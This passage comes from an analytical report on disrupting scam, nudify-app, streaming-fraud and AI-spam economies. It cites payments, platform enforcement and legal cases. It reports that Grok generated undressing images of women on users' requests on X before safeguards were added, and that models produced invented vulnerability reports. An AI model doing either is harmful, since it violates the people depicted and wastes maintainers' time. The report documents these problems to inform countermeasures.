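Chainalysis estimated that cryptocurrency laundering rose to more than $82 billion in 2025, the year Huione closed, and that Chinese-language networks handled $16.1 billion of it (Bloomberg's *Chinese Money Laundering Groups Drive Crypto Crime* (2026)). These totals include the proceeds of hacking and other crimes as well as scams.

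### Telegram and Tether as chokepoints

Marketplaces have struggled to move their customers off Telegram. Huione tried to move its users to another app, ChatMe, but few followed. Xinbi promoted an app called SafeW, but its escrow channel there had about 18,600 subscribers in late January 2026, compared with 346,000 on Telegram. Xinbi had more success with its new wallet app, XinbiPay, which took in more than $94 million in its first month.

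This suggests that a persistent ban by Telegram could hurt these markets far more than the single round of removals in 2025. The software campaign against card accounts worked the same way, because the complainant went after every replacement. Telegram has little financial reason to enforce such a ban. *US disrupts Xinbi Guarantee marketplace fueling the cyber scam economy* (Reddick, 2026) reported that US authorities obtained a court warrant in September 2026 to seize Xinbi's channels, and that its main channel disappeared. The Treasury also sanctioned the companies behind SafeW and XinbiPay.

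The $52.8 million seized from 52 wallets was about a day and a half of Xinbi's trade. A one-off loss of that size would not ruin a market that handled billions of dollars a year. The damage to trust may be greater, because $12 million of it was in two wallets that collected sellers' payments. Users rely on a marketplace to keep their deposits safe, and it can't guarantee that if Tether can freeze them. Xinbi's administrators complained to users about Tether's "arbitrary freezing of addresses" and said that recovering the funds was harder than they had expected.

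They also announced a switch to USDD, a stablecoin that is harder to seize. Robinson expected Xinbi to try to rebuild but thought the sanctions would make this very difficult.

So far, the evidence on cryptocurrency mostly shows trade moving to other channels, with a possible fall after Tudou closed. Tracing companies measure the volume of payments, not what launderers charge. Switching to USDD could raise those charges, because far fewer people trade it than USDT and a launderer who accepts it has to find somebody willing to exchange it. If launderers start taking a larger cut of payments in USDD, the freezes will have made fraud less profitable even if Xinbi survives.

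## What keeps nudify services in business, and what has interrupted them?

Nudify services have lost apps, advertisements, web addresses and payment accounts, and have usually found substitutes. Operators must now hide more and pay more people to handle their money, but there is no good evidence that the trade has shrunk. Websites, image models and social media accounts are cheap to replace. Companies such as app stores and payment firms would be harder to replace, but they have mostly acted only after somebody complained.

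### How the services earn money

The customer uploads a photograph, receives a few fake images for free, and pays for more. *Mapping the ‘Nudify’ Tools Ecosystem* (2026), by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research group that studies online abuse and extremism, found that many services start at about $1 an image. Sites that sell credits charge 10 to 50 cents per image, and monthly subscriptions usually cost $10 to $20. Generating images costs the operator little because most services build on general image models that anyone can download, such as Stable Diffusion.

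Nudify services find customers through affiliate programmes, which pay promoters up to 40% of what the customers they bring in spend, much as spam pharmacies did. One service advertises that it has paid out $2.6 million in commissions, though the research company Graphika could not verify the claim. If it paid at most 40%, that would mean at least $6.5 million in sales through affiliates.

*It Takes a Forum* (2026) studied six Reddit communities for sexual AI images, where up to 42% of posts mentioned a commercial nudify app. Most of the ten busiest promoters shared referral links to more than one app, so closing a single service would cost them little income.

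There are also fewer operators than websites. ISD examined 28 busy sites closely and found at least 12 clusters with signs of common ownership, such as the same browser icon or support email address. An operator with several sites can aim each one at a different audience and still have the others if one goes down. Bellingcat's *Behind a Secretive Global Network of Non-Consensual Deepfake Pornography* (2024) had earlier traced links between several of the largest services of the time.

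### Estimates of the market

The best-known estimate of income comes from Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception. In *AI Nudifiers continue to reach millions and make millions*, Lakatos and Mantzarlis (2025) reviewed 85 websites and estimated that together they drew 18.5 million visitors a month and earned up to $36 million a year. Thred's *AI nudify websites are reportedly making millions* gives the 18.5 million as a six-month total, which can't be right because ten of the largest sites alone had about 10 million visits a month in 2025.

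The Tech Transparency Project, an American watchdog group, looked at phone apps in two reports, *Broken Promises* (January 2026) and *Dangerous by Design* (April 2026), using download and revenue figures from an analytics firm.

| Estimate | Services covered | Audience | Income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graphika, 2023 | 34 website operators | 24 million visitors in a month | No estimate |
| Lakatos and Mantzarlis, July 2025 | 85 websites | 18.5 million visitors a month | Up to $36 million a year |
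| ISD, March 2026 | 181 websites | 40.1 million visitors a month | No estimate |
| Tech Transparency Project, January 2026 | 55 Google and 47 Apple apps | 705 million downloads since launch | $117 million since launch |
| Tech Transparency Project, April 2026 | Apps found through store searches | 483 million downloads since launch | $122 million since launch |

ISD's audience estimate is more than twice Indicator's, mainly because ISD counted more than twice as many sites. Both estimates come to roughly 220,000 monthly visitors per site. ISD also included face-swap and photo-editing sites if they could produce sexual images of a real person. The three website estimates don't show whether the market is growing, because Graphika found more visitors at 34 services in 2023 than Indicator found at 85 sites two years later.

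Indicator's upper estimate works out at about 16 cents per visit. If a paying customer spends $10, about one visit in 60 leads to a payment. At that rate, ISD's audience would bring in about $78 million a year, but ISD's additional sites may earn less per visit.

The app figures are totals since each app's launch, so they aren't directly comparable with yearly website income. They also cover every use of the apps, and the analytics data can't separate people who make fake nudes from the many who pay for a face-swap app to put themselves into a film scene.

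This problem is much larger in the group's most recent figure, $3.9 billion in revenue from nudify apps "such as Grok", which Sherman (2026) cites in *Apple and Google Must Answer for 'Nudify' Apps*, a campaigner's opinion piece. Grok is xAI's general chatbot, and most of its subscribers presumably pay for other things. In April the Tech Transparency Project had left Grok out because the app refused to undress women in the group's tests.

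### App stores

Apple and Google control the stores where most people get phone apps. Both ban sexual apps, review what developers submit and take a share of the revenue. An operator removed from both stores can still run a website but loses access to people who look for apps on their phones.

For its April study, the Tech Transparency Project searched both stores for seven terms, such as "undress" and "face swap", and tested the top ten results with AI-made photographs of women who don't exist. About 40% of the apps could show the woman naked or barely dressed. The stores' autocomplete suggested searches that led to more such apps. In three of the seven Apple searches, the top result was a paid ad for such an app, so Apple earned money from advertising as well as sales.

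| 2026 | What happened in the app stores |
|---|---|
| January | The Tech Transparency Project reports 102 app listings, and each company removes more than two dozen apps |
| March | ISD still finds nudify apps in both stores by searching for obvious terms |
| April | After the second study, Apple removes 15 apps and Google seven |
| June | ISD repeats its searches and finds none |
| July | San Francisco's city attorney names 13 apps that are still on sale |
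| October | Apple bans apps that hide a nudify function from its reviewers |
| November | Journalists report more than 400 ordinary-looking apps that could make deepfakes |

ISD's searches in June returned no results, which shows that the stores had dealt with apps that openly advertised the function. Apps with the same function under a harmless description would not have appeared. *Apple’s new App Store rules crack down on AI nudification* (Mendes, 2026) describes Apple's response to this tactic. According to a Swiss report, *Apple verschärft App-Store-Regeln gegen Nudify-Apps und KI-Deepfakes* (Rechsteiner, 2026), developers who switch on a hidden function after Apple's review can now lose their developer account as well as the app. Losing the account is more serious because the developer needs it to sell anything else in the store.

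An app that hides its nudify function won't attract people who search the store for that function, so its developer has to reach them through forums, videos or advertisements elsewhere. Nobody has measured how many customers developers lose this way.

Some developers changed their products instead. Two apps that had produced nude images in January went no further than a bikini in April. These apps also offered ordinary video or face-swap features, so their developers had a legitimate business to protect, unlike developers who sell only fake nudes.

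The removals also depended on outsiders to do the searching. According to Online Journalism Awards' *Exposing the scourge of AI nudifiers*, companies typically acted quickly once Indicator's reporters contacted them and never disputed the findings.

### Advertising, search and spam

ISD estimated how people reached the ten most-visited websites between December 2025 and February 2026.

| How visitors arrived | Share of 161 million visits |
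|---|---|
| Directly, for example by typing the address | 52.5% |
| Through a search engine | 25.0% |
| Through a link on another website | 16.1% |
| Through social media | 3.6% |
| Through display advertising | 2.7% |

These are estimates by a web analytics company, and some of the "direct" visits probably came from links in messaging apps, which such companies struggle to trace. Even so, removing every social media link and display advertisement would at first reduce visits to the large sites by only about 6%. The loss would grow over time if many of today's direct visitors first found the sites through those links or advertisements.

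Facebook and Instagram together supplied only about 0.5% of the visits. Meta's ads matter more to small services. Indicator's *Meta is still running thousands of ads for AI nudifiers* found that the ads usually promoted sites with tens of thousands of visits a month, while the largest services relied on adult websites, content creators and repeat customers. A successful crackdown on these ads would therefore mainly stop new competitors from growing.

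Meta promised to crack down on ads for nudify apps in June 2025, when it also sued a Hong Kong company that had advertised such apps on its platforms. The ads continued. In *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year*, Mantzarlis (2025) counted at least 9,156 between 10 September and early December 2025, and Indicator's later audit found another 4,431. These are minimum counts, since reporters can miss ads, and they don't show how many people saw each one.

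Some of the newer ads led to services that took customers' money but never delivered a nude image. These customers have good reason to ask their bank for a refund, but many would probably be too embarrassed.

*(Don’t) Look at This Photograph* (Patane, Graphika, March 2026) describes how promoters adapted to moderation. On Facebook, they replaced words like "undress" with promises of "spicy" videos beside blurred pictures of women. The links led to harmless-looking addresses that redirected people to the real service, and some of these sites showed automated checkers a different page. One network of Facebook pages ran ads for four services, which suggests that the network sold advertising to any operator who would pay.

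On X, about 45,000 accounts posted more than 74,000 messages promoting a single service in 11 months. They averaged fewer than two messages each, so losing any one account had little effect. The ten busiest accounts drew almost no engagement, so the campaign may have brought in few customers.

Search engines are a much larger source of visitors, and ISD found no sign that they had cut the services off. Ordinary searches on Google, Bing and Yahoo returned links to the services on the first page, often through articles that ranked nudify tools, including one on a crochet website. Promoters also tried to influence search results. Patane found advertising documents planted on dozens of university and government websites, which search engines tend to treat as trustworthy. Promoters had also used an AI chat platform to write articles that were "ready to rank on Google" and left the chats public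 for search engines to find.

Chatbots may become another route to the sites. When ISD asked six chatbots for a list of nudify apps, all six refused, including Grok. But Patane saw Grok recommend services by name and link to them when users on X asked which app had made a picture. The difference may come from the wording of the question or the version of Grok.

### Sign-in tools, hosting and web addresses

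Many services let customers log in with a Google account. Lakatos and Mantzarlis found the option on 53 of 85 sites in July 2025, and Mantzarlis found it on six of ten leading sites that December. If Google withdrew it, a customer would have to register with an email address and password. That would put off some people, especially those who only want to try a free image, but the service could still operate.

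Hosting looks like a better target because a few companies supply so much of it. Of the 181 sites ISD studied, 58% route their traffic through Cloudflare and another 16% run on Vercel, a hosting company. ISD argues that a few such providers could disrupt much of the trade, but that operators can move quickly because they use standard software. BogusBazaar's fake shops relied on Cloudflare even more heavily, and they too could have found alternatives. Disruption would last only if several providers refused the same customers, and each would first need to know which sites belonged to the same operator.

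Losing a supplier can permanently close a site that depends on data it can't replace. In May 2025 the best-known website for sharing deepfake pornography shut down after a service provider cut it off, a case that *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026) also describes. According to the site's notice, lost data had made it impossible to continue. A sharing site depends on years of uploads and the community around them. A nudify service may be harder to close this way, because it needs only a model and some software, and the operator can keep copies of both.

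Web addresses may matter more to nudify services than to spam pharmacies, because half of the visits to the largest nudify sites are direct. Booters lost most of their visitors when police seizures forced them to change address. A nudify operator can reduce such losses by telling customers where to go next. Some Telegram bots that make fake nudes already do this by giving instructions in the bot's description and linking to backups.

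### Cards, cryptocurrency and Telegram Stars

ISD's software found references to Square on 39 of 181 nudify sites, Stripe on 25 and PayPal on 20, but the researchers didn't test whether those payments worked. When they followed the payment process by hand on 28 sites, "pay by card" often led to a cryptocurrency intermediary. The customer enters card details as usual, and the intermediary converts the money and passes it on to the site.

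Intermediaries that take card payments and pay nudify sites in cryptocurrency solve a problem that booters (sites selling denial-of-service attacks) faced when they lost PayPal, because most booter customers would not switch to Bitcoin. A nudify customer who pays through an intermediary may not notice the cryptocurrency at all, and the customer's bank may see what looks like an ordinary purchase of cryptocurrency. But the intermediary still needs somebody to accept cards on its behalf, so cutting off that service could disrupt many sites at once.

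One site with more than a million visitors a month recruits "dealers" who accept customers' money through personal accounts on payment apps such as Venmo and Revolut and forward it to the site. On its recruitment form, the site promises earnings of $1,000 to $5,000 a month. The dealers act as money mules, except that the money comes from willing customers. Their pay is some evidence that payment restrictions work, because an operator with a secure merchant account would have no reason to share its income with them.

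Telegram Stars are harder to cut off from outside. Customers buy this in-app currency through Apple or Google and spend it on Telegram. Most of the nudify bots ISD studied accept Stars, as do at least four of the 28 websites. Apple and Google see only the purchase of Stars, not what customers spend them on. Telegram knows which bot received the Stars and could refuse to pay its owner, but ISD reports no general effort to do so. A 2024 Wired investigation found that Telegram seemed to remove nudify bots only after journalists reported them.

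No one has used test purchases against these accounts as persistently as the software company did against sellers of pirated copies. The people in the fake images usually don't know which site made them, and they have no trademark to enforce. ISD decided on ethical grounds not to pay the operators, and its staff never generated an image. A police force could buy credits without uploading a photograph, and the purchase would often be enough to identify the intermediary and its bank.

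### Laws and lawsuits

American federal law mainly targets the images. The Take It Down Act, signed in May 2025, makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-made ones, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. It does not ban selling the tools that make them. Two weeks after the Act passed, Indicator's *AI nudifiers pivot to video* found ten nudify services still using mainstream platforms. In an early federal action against fake nudes, the Justice Department seized websites that published them, according to TechSpot's *Justice Department seizes websites that published deepfake nudes of famous women* (2026). Seizing those websites does not shut down the services that make the images.

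In August 2024 San Francisco's city attorney, David Chiu, sued the owners of 16 of the most-visited nudify websites. By June 2025 ten sites had gone offline or become inaccessible in California, partly because companies that register web addresses had cooperated, according to the San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney shuts down 10 websites that create nonconsensual deepfake pornography* (2025). One company that had run two sites agreed to pay $100,000 and never to operate such a site again.

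The fine is small. Indicator's upper estimate works out at about $420,000 a year per website, so two average sites would earn $100,000 in roughly six weeks. The permanent ban is a stronger penalty if the city can recognise the same people under another company name. Web traffic did not show an effect on the trade. In October 2025, ten leading sites had 4% more visits than six months earlier, and the main address of one frequently reported service had more than twice its earlier monthly average.

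The operators' company structures make such cases slow. ISD identified 14 companies behind the sites, in countries including Argentina and the Seychelles. One of the busiest services had a company registered in England, at an address that included a private home in Norwich, and another in Belize. Its terms of service were governed by Estonian law. It used separate companies to collect the money and provide the service.

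An English company helps an operator look respectable to payment firms, but it may now be a liability because it also gives the police a company and address to investigate. Since February 2026 it has been a crime in Britain to create a fake intimate image of an adult without consent, or to ask someone else to. The Crime and Policing Act, which became law on 29 April, also makes it a crime to supply a nudification tool. On 1 April, 163 of the 181 sites were accessible from the UK, and only two checked visitors' ages. The Act is too recent for anyone to have measured its effect.

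Other officials have turned to the companies that serve the operators. In August 2025, 47 state and territorial attorneys general wrote to Visa, Mastercard, PayPal, Apple Pay and other payment firms, asking them to refuse known sellers of deepfake nudes and to look for such sellers themselves. ISD still found the firms' logos on nudify sites seven months later, although a logo does not prove that payment through that firm works.

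The letter may matter more as evidence in later cases. In July 2026, Chiu wrote to Apple and Google about the 13 apps and gave the companies 28 days to respond. According to InternetUA's *Apple та Google мають видаляти додатки для оголення зображень людей* (2026), a Ukrainian report, he said in the letters that both had known for almost a year that they were processing illegal payments. California law allows action against companies that knowingly or recklessly help create nudified images. Malwarebytes' *AI nudify apps spark legal scrutiny of Apple and Google's profits* (2026) describes the dispute as one about payment systems rather than moderation. Apple replied that it had removed three of the apps and was closing their developers' accounts.

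Minnesota passed a broad ban on nudify technology in 2026, and xAI sued to block it on free speech grounds under the US Constitution. Masnick (2026), who edits the technology site Techdirt, condemns nudify apps but thinks the law covers so much lawful image editing that it will fail. If he is right, laws that target knowing suppliers may last longer than laws that target the software.

### Lawful work that payment firms also cut off

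Pressure from payment companies has also affected people who share adult images, models and games, many of them legally. Civitai, a website where users exchange customised image models, lost its card processor in May 2025 because it hosted adult material. The same month, it banned models that reproduce a real person's face and body, citing new laws as well as payment pressure.

The ban removed models of real people that nudify operators and hobbyists had used. Researchers have counted almost 35,000 such models available for download, most of them on such marketplaces. But a model is a small file that anyone can copy, and users soon moved thousands of the removed ones to another hosting site. Makers of harmful models also have other ways to earn money. *Monet* (2026) examined 5,405 models adapted for harmful uses and found links in their descriptions to donation pages, paid memberships and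 private messaging channels.

Pressure through payment firms can also affect lawful content. In July 2025, after an Australian campaign group complained to payment firms about games depicting rape and incest, the video game store Steam removed many sexual games and banned content that broke the rules of its payment processors and banks. A smaller store, itch.io, hid all its adult games from search while it reviewed them. Makers of lawful games unrelated to the complaint lost sales in the meantime.

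Mastercard replied that it had not evaluated any game or required restrictions on game stores, and that it allows all lawful purchases. Valve, which owns Steam, said Mastercard had not spoken to it directly, but that its payment processors and their banks had rejected its policy of selling legal games, citing a Mastercard rule against transactions that could damage the brand. Both accounts can be true, because a card network can write a vague rule and leave the banks to apply it, and the banks have reason to be stricter than the network intended.

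Suppose a bank earns $3,000 a year from a small adult games maker and expects a $25,000 fine if the maker breaks the rules. Once the chance of a fine is above 12%, the bank would lose money on average by keeping the maker, so it should drop a business that may be almost 88% likely to be acceptable. The maker can't challenge that decision in court as it could a government ban.

People who sell sexual services or images of themselves have been losing payment accounts for longer than nudify services have. According to *Safer Digital Intimacy For Sex Workers And Beyond* (2024), American payment apps and banks freeze or close sex workers' accounts whether or not the work is legal, and often keep the money. US law does not require them to freeze or close the accounts, the paper says. A narrower rule, such as a ban on selling sexual images of identifiable people without proof of consent, would reach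 nudify services while sparing most lawful sellers. Someone would still have to check that proof, and banks would still lose little by refusing doubtful cases.

### When the images are free

In late December 2025, large numbers of X users began asking Grok to undress women in photographs the women had posted. Grok replied publicly beneath the original picture, free of charge. Sherman writes that Grok sexualised an estimated 3.5 million people, but the news report she links to appears to be about roughly 3 million images made in 11 days, and one person can appear in many images. ISD found more than 428,000 posts asking Grok to change a woman's clothes or appearance between November 2025 and 1 April 2026, most of them before 11 January.

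None of the measures against sellers would have stopped this, because users needed no nudify app, advertisement or payment, and X itself was the host. xAI, which also runs X, limited image editing to paying users on 9 January and added safeguards against undressing on 14 January. By late March, ISD judged that Grok had stopped producing the images people asked for. Requests fell to about 33,000 in February and 15,000 in March, although fading news coverage could explain some of the drop.

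A free tool run by one company is easier to stop than 181 websites, if the company is willing. xAI acted only after public anger and official investigations in several countries. It had the technical means to act much earlier, so a lack of chokepoints does not explain the delay. In November 2026 Virginia and Oregon sued SpaceX, which now owns xAI, over its handling of sexualised images.

Free images also limit what cutting sellers' income can achieve. When a site stops taking a customer's card, he may give up, as many booter customers did, or he may get the image free elsewhere. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026) found 4chan users sharing links to downloadable models and general image tools as well as to commercial nudify sites. Some users made fake nudes of strangers on request, apparently for admiration, and others called them "wizards". ISD points out that payment restrictions cannot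 stop people who run an open-weight model on their own computers.

Measures against sellers can still prevent harm because the commercial services are the easiest to use. Running a model at home takes some skill and a suitable computer, whereas a schoolboy can use a nudify site with one photograph and no technical knowledge. How much harm these measures prevent depends on how many customers would switch to a free alternative, and nobody has measured that. The Grok episode could have shown this if researchers had tracked weekly visits to paid sites before and after xAI closed the free route.

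The free and paid markets can also depend on the same model. One iPhone app that the Tech Transparency Project tested for its April study sent users' photographs to xAI and returned a picture of a woman naked from the waist up. xAI had restricted Grok on X months earlier. The developer said it had not known that Grok could produce such images, and tightened the app's settings. A safeguard in the model itself would have covered every app that used it.

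## What happens when platforms stop paying for mass-produced content?

Platforms that pay for content, unlike fraud victims, can change what they pay for. In the two best-documented cases, this change has not reduced the number of submissions. Deezer, a French music streaming service, refuses to pay for streams it judges fake, yet it receives about nine times as many AI-generated tracks a day as in January 2025. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, stopped paying for reports of security flaws at the end of January 2026. By April they were receiving more reports than ever, although the quality of the reports had improved.

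Deezer hosts AI-generated songs, labels them and still pays for genuine plays. Submitting AI-generated content becomes deception when the operator lies to the payer, for example by claiming that people listened to a song, that a known band recorded it, or that a program has a flaw that doesn't exist. A payer that can detect the lie can refuse to pay without banning AI content.

### How fake listeners take other musicians' royalties

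A streaming service sets aside a share of its revenue for royalties and divides it in proportion to streams. For example, if a service has $3 million to share out in a month with a billion streams, each stream earns 0.3 cents. If a fraudster adds 20 million fake streams, the same $3 million is divided among 1.02 billion streams. The fraudster collects about $58,800, and a band with a million genuine streams gets $2,941 instead of $3,000.

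The service pays out $3 million whether or not some of the listeners are fake, and it gains a little if the fake ones have paid subscriptions. The loss is spread across thousands of musicians, few of whom would notice it.

Michael Smith, a North Carolina musician, ran this scheme from 2017 to 2024. The U.S. Department of Justice's indictment, *United States of America v. Michael Smith* (2024), describes how he bought email accounts in bulk, used them to open streaming accounts in false names, and had software play his songs around the clock. In October 2017 he emailed himself a calculation that 1,040 accounts could each play about 636 songs a day, for a total of 661,440 daily streams, which would earn $1.2 million a year at half a cent per stream.

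His royalty estimate was too high. In February 2024 he boasted of 4 billion streams and $12 million since 2019, or 0.3 cents per stream. Even at that rate, an account playing 636 songs a day would earn about $57 a month, while a place on a family subscription plan cost only a few dollars.

Smith needed AI music to get past the platforms' fraud checks. "If we get too many streams on one song it comes down," he wrote in 2019. His own catalogue and a publicist's that he used for a while were both too small to keep the number of plays per song low. From 2018 the head of an AI music company supplied him with thousands of songs a week, and Smith gave them randomly generated titles such as "Zygotic Washstands" and artist names such as "Calm Baseball".

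By June 2019 the scheme was earning about $110,000 a month, of which the supplier took 10%. A modern music generator would have saved Smith most of that $11,000, a modest gain for him. Such generators matter more to people who could never have found a supplier like his. Smith would still have had his other expenses. Between 2020 and 2023 he put $1.3 million into debit cards in false names so that his accounts would not all appear to have the same owner.

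The scheme also continued despite several warnings. In 2018 one distributor, a company that delivers songs to streaming services, told Smith that services had reported abuse and that it planned to remove his releases. By March 2019 he was working with another distributor, and a streaming service had concluded that he was faking streams. He denied the accusations each time and carried on for about five more years. WSOC TV's *Cornelius man sentenced to prison for streaming music fraud scheme* (2026) reports 80.9 million streams in one month of 2023, about four times what he had planned in 2017.

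Smith pleaded guilty to conspiracy to commit wire fraud in March 2026 and agreed to forfeit $8,091,843.64, according to Stereogum. On 6 October a judge sentenced him to 18 months in prison (U.S. Department of Justice, *North Carolina Man Sentenced To 18 Months In Prison*, 2026). Prosecutors had wanted closer to four years. *Music industry welcomes eighteen month prison sentence for streaming fraudster* (Cooke, 2026) reports that his was the first such conviction in the United States. The forfeiture probably removes most of what Smith kept, but other fraudsters can learn little from one conviction about their chance of being caught.

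### What Deezer counts

Since January 2025, Deezer has run software that detects fully AI-generated tracks by the traces that music generators leave in the sound. The table collects figures the company released over 18 months, as reported in Music In Africa's *AI-generated music now makes up a third of daily uploads to Deezer* and *AI-generated music surges on Deezer as synthetic uploads spike sharply*, The Next Web's *Over half the music uploaded to Deezer is now AI* (2026), an article by the law firm Venable (2026), and Deezer's *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026).

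| | AI tracks a day | Share of uploads | Share of all streams |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 10,000 | About 10% | – |
| April 2025 | 20,000 | 18% | – |
| November 2025 | 50,000 | 34% | 0.5% |
| January 2026 | 60,000 | 39% | – |
| April 2026 | 75,000 | 44% | 1–3% |
| June 2026 | 90,000 | Over 50% on peak days | 1–3% |

Deezer found that up to 85% of the streams of AI tracks in 2025 were fraudulent, compared with 8% across its whole catalogue. It concludes that most people who upload AI tracks intend fraud. The figures don't show this, because they measure streams rather than uploaders. A few operators with many bots could produce most of the fake streams even if most uploaders used no bots.

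Most fake listening seems to involve music that isn't AI-generated. Deezer found that 8% of all streams were fraudulent. If AI tracks get 3% of streams and 85% of those are fake, those fake streams make up about 2.6% of all streams, or a third of the fraudulent ones. If AI tracks get 0.5% of streams, as they did in November 2025, their share of fraudulent streams would be about a twentieth.

Some of the listening to AI-generated music is genuine. Wendel (2026), in *Deezer-Ipsos Survey*, reports that 57% of the more than 53,000 people who moved to Deezer from other services in October 2026 already had at least one fully AI-generated track in their playlists. In the accompanying survey, 74% of streaming users thought they had none.

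Deezer removes fake streams from the royalty calculation and keeps all AI tracks out of its recommendations. Uploads of AI tracks kept rising anyway, probably because an uploader loses little income when one service refuses to pay. Distributors send a song to many services at once, and Deezer is much smaller than Spotify or Apple Music.

### What unpaid streams do to the return on uploading

Suppose one operator has 10,000 AI songs and 1,000 bot accounts that play them 18 million times a month. At 0.3 cents a stream, that brings in $54,000. The operator spends $12,000, of which $3,000 goes to subscriptions and the rest to songs, computers and disguised internet connections. A second operator uploads 10,000 songs without any bots, gets 200,000 genuine plays a month, earns $600 and spends $100.

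| What the services do | Monthly profit with bots | Monthly profit without bots |
|---|---|---|
| Pay for every stream | $42,000 | $500 |
| One service with a tenth of the streams refuses to pay for fakes | $36,600 | $500 |
| All services detect half of the fakes | $15,000 | $500 |
| All services detect 80% of the fakes | −$1,200 | $500 |
| Songs with fewer than 1,000 streams a year earn nothing | $42,000 | −$100 |
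| Each subscriber's fee goes only to the musicians that subscriber plays | −$9,900 | About $500 |

The bots stop being profitable when streaming services detect about 78% of the fake streams. Even with perfect detection, one service acting alone removes only 13% of the profit.

The rule about 1,000 streams resembles one that Spotify introduced in 2024, according to Rolling Stone India. It would barely affect the operator with bots, whose songs get 21,600 plays a year each. It works against people who upload huge numbers of songs and hope for a few plays of each. Small musicians also lose income, but only about $2.70 for a song with 900 genuine streams.

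Under the last rule in the table, a bot can never bring in more than its own subscription, so the service doesn't need to detect bots. The example assumes the service passes on 70% of each fee. SoundCloud has paid some musicians this way since 2021. A fraudster could still profit by playing songs through hijacked accounts, because the real owners would be paying for the subscriptions.

In July 2026 Deezer announced that it would also delete AI tracks used for fraud and those that nobody had streamed for six months. Deleting unplayed tracks can't reduce anyone's royalties, because those tracks earn none. When Deezer deletes a track used for fraud, the operator loses a song that was almost free to make. Losing bot accounts would be more expensive. By August 2026 Deezer had detected more than 42 million AI tracks (Wendel, 2026, *AI music toggle lets users filter content*). It was still considering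 whether to stop paying for AI tracks with genuine listeners.

None of these rules covers impersonation. Begeek's *Spotify piégé par de faux morceaux IA sur de vraies pages d’artistes* (2026) describes how a fraudster generates a song and a cover picture, sends them through a distributor, and claims to be an existing band. The song then appears on the band's own page on Spotify, Apple Music and other services, and the royalties can go to the impostor. A bot detector would not flag the plays, because they come from real fans. To prevent this, the service or distributor would have to ask the band before publishing a new song under its name, which would delay honest releases a little.

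### Websites and videos that live on advertising

Content farms that run websites earn money when visitors see or click on advertisements. Advertising networks sell the space, keep a share of the revenue and pay the rest to the site. In June 2023 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, found advertisements for 141 well-known brands on sites full of AI-generated text. Google's network had placed more than 90% of those advertisements. Most of the advertisers didn't know where their money was going.

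Some operators also fake their audience. In an article published by O'Reilly, two fraud specialists describe schemes that use AI to generate views and clicks for advertising revenue. The measurement company DoubleVerify found three times as many fake iPhone apps in 2025 as in earlier years, and six times as many Android ones. Those counts depend on how hard the company looked and include apps that did not need a generative model.

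Google can cut a content farm's income by not placing ads on its pages or by sending it fewer visitors from search. In March 2024 it banned "scaled content abuse", meaning the production of many pages mainly to manipulate search rankings. The ban applies whether a person or a model wrote the pages, and useful AI-written pages are still allowed. Google expected its changes that month to cut low-quality, unoriginal content in search results by 40%, and later reported a 45% reduction.

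That is Google's own measure of what searchers see. It doesn't show what the sites' owners earned. The forum users who complained of falling income from search spam mostly blamed AI summaries and chatbots, not this rule.

Social platforms have changed their payment rules too:

- **YouTube** clarified in July 2025 that channels can't earn advertising money from mass-produced or repetitive videos. Such videos were already ineligible, and creators may still use AI.
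- **Facebook** announced the same month that accounts which repeatedly repost other people's material would lose payments for a time and reach fewer people. It had acted against about 500,000 accounts for spam and fake engagement in the first half of 2025.
- **X** has based its payments since November 2024 on how paying subscribers respond to a post, which makes free bot accounts less useful. In March 2026 it added a 90-day suspension of payments for creators who post AI-made war videos without labelling them.

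None of the three announcements compared creators' output or income before and after. Facebook's figure of 500,000 accounts is a count of removals, which is as hard to interpret as Meta's counts of deleted scam ads.

The rules also differ in what they cost the platform. YouTube normally keeps 45% of the advertising money from a full-length video. If it stops paying a channel but still shows ads on its videos, it can keep all the money. Removing the videos would not reduce the operator's income from them any further, but YouTube would lose its own share.

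### What happened when curl stopped paying for bug reports

A bug bounty is a reward for reporting a security flaw. If a programme pays $500 for a confirmed flaw and a model can write a plausible report for 50 cents, the sender breaks even when one report in a thousand succeeds, but someone at the programme has to read all thousand.

curl runs in billions of devices, and a small team handles its security reports. Through 2025 the team received a growing number of confident, detailed reports of flaws that did not exist. It ended its bounty at the end of January 2026, on the grounds that a reward gives people "too strong incentives to find and make up 'problems' in bad faith", according to TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*.

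The number of reports fell at first. In *Daniel's week February 12, 2026*, curl's founder Daniel Stenberg (2026) wrote that it was too early to say why. He had also moved reporting from HackerOne, a platform for bug reports, to the code-hosting site GitHub, and that alone could have put people off. Some invented reports were still arriving.

In March the project went back to HackerOne, still without rewards. By 11 April reports were arriving at just over twice the 2025 rate, according to Stenberg's update for that week. On his blog, daniel.haxx.se, he wrote that the team now confirmed 15–16% of reports as real vulnerabilities, at least as high a share as before the flood of AI reports began. More of the remaining reports pointed to ordinary bugs, and invented reports were no longer a problem.

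Stenberg attributed this to a change in tools rather than the end of payment. When someone asked what had changed, he replied under his username, bagder, "we changed nothing, the tooling changed". People from 27 other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, told him they saw the same trend. Those projects had not all ended a bounty at the same time, so better models are the likelier explanation.

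Ending the reward may still have kept some bad reports away from curl. Google kept paying for flaws in its open-source software, and in October 2026 it stopped accepting reports about its products under that programme because so many automated submissions were invalid (Keverenge 2026, *Google praised AI for finding bugs*; Markovic 2026, *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*). The contrast fits the idea that money attracts bad reports, but Google's programme covers far more software and may count trivial flaws as invalid.

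Money was never the only reward for reporting vulnerabilities, because a researcher whose name appears on a published one can use it to find work. One person who reported a bug to curl wanted the project to publish a vulnerability entry for it, though the team considered the bug harmless, and took the case to MITRE, which oversees the public list of vulnerabilities. MITRE took from February to June 2026 to reject the request.

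Better reports created a different problem for maintainers, who can dismiss an invented flaw but have to fix, document and announce a real one, however unlikely it is to hurt anybody. Stenberg describes models that find combinations of options no real program would use. curl accepted no vulnerability reports in July 2026. Since 26 October it has asked people to report minor flaws in public, where anyone can help to assess them. Stenberg attributes this change entirely to the "avalanche" of reports described on daniel.haxx.se. Over 90% of past submissions fell below the two most serious grades.

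Bounty platforms are also turning to automatic checks. HackerOne had a record third quarter in 2026, up 22% from the second, and a smaller platform, HackenProof, sorts 70% of submissions without human involvement, according to CoinLab's *Bug bounty platforms use AI to triage a flood of AI-made reports* (2026).

### Magazines, bookshops and reviews

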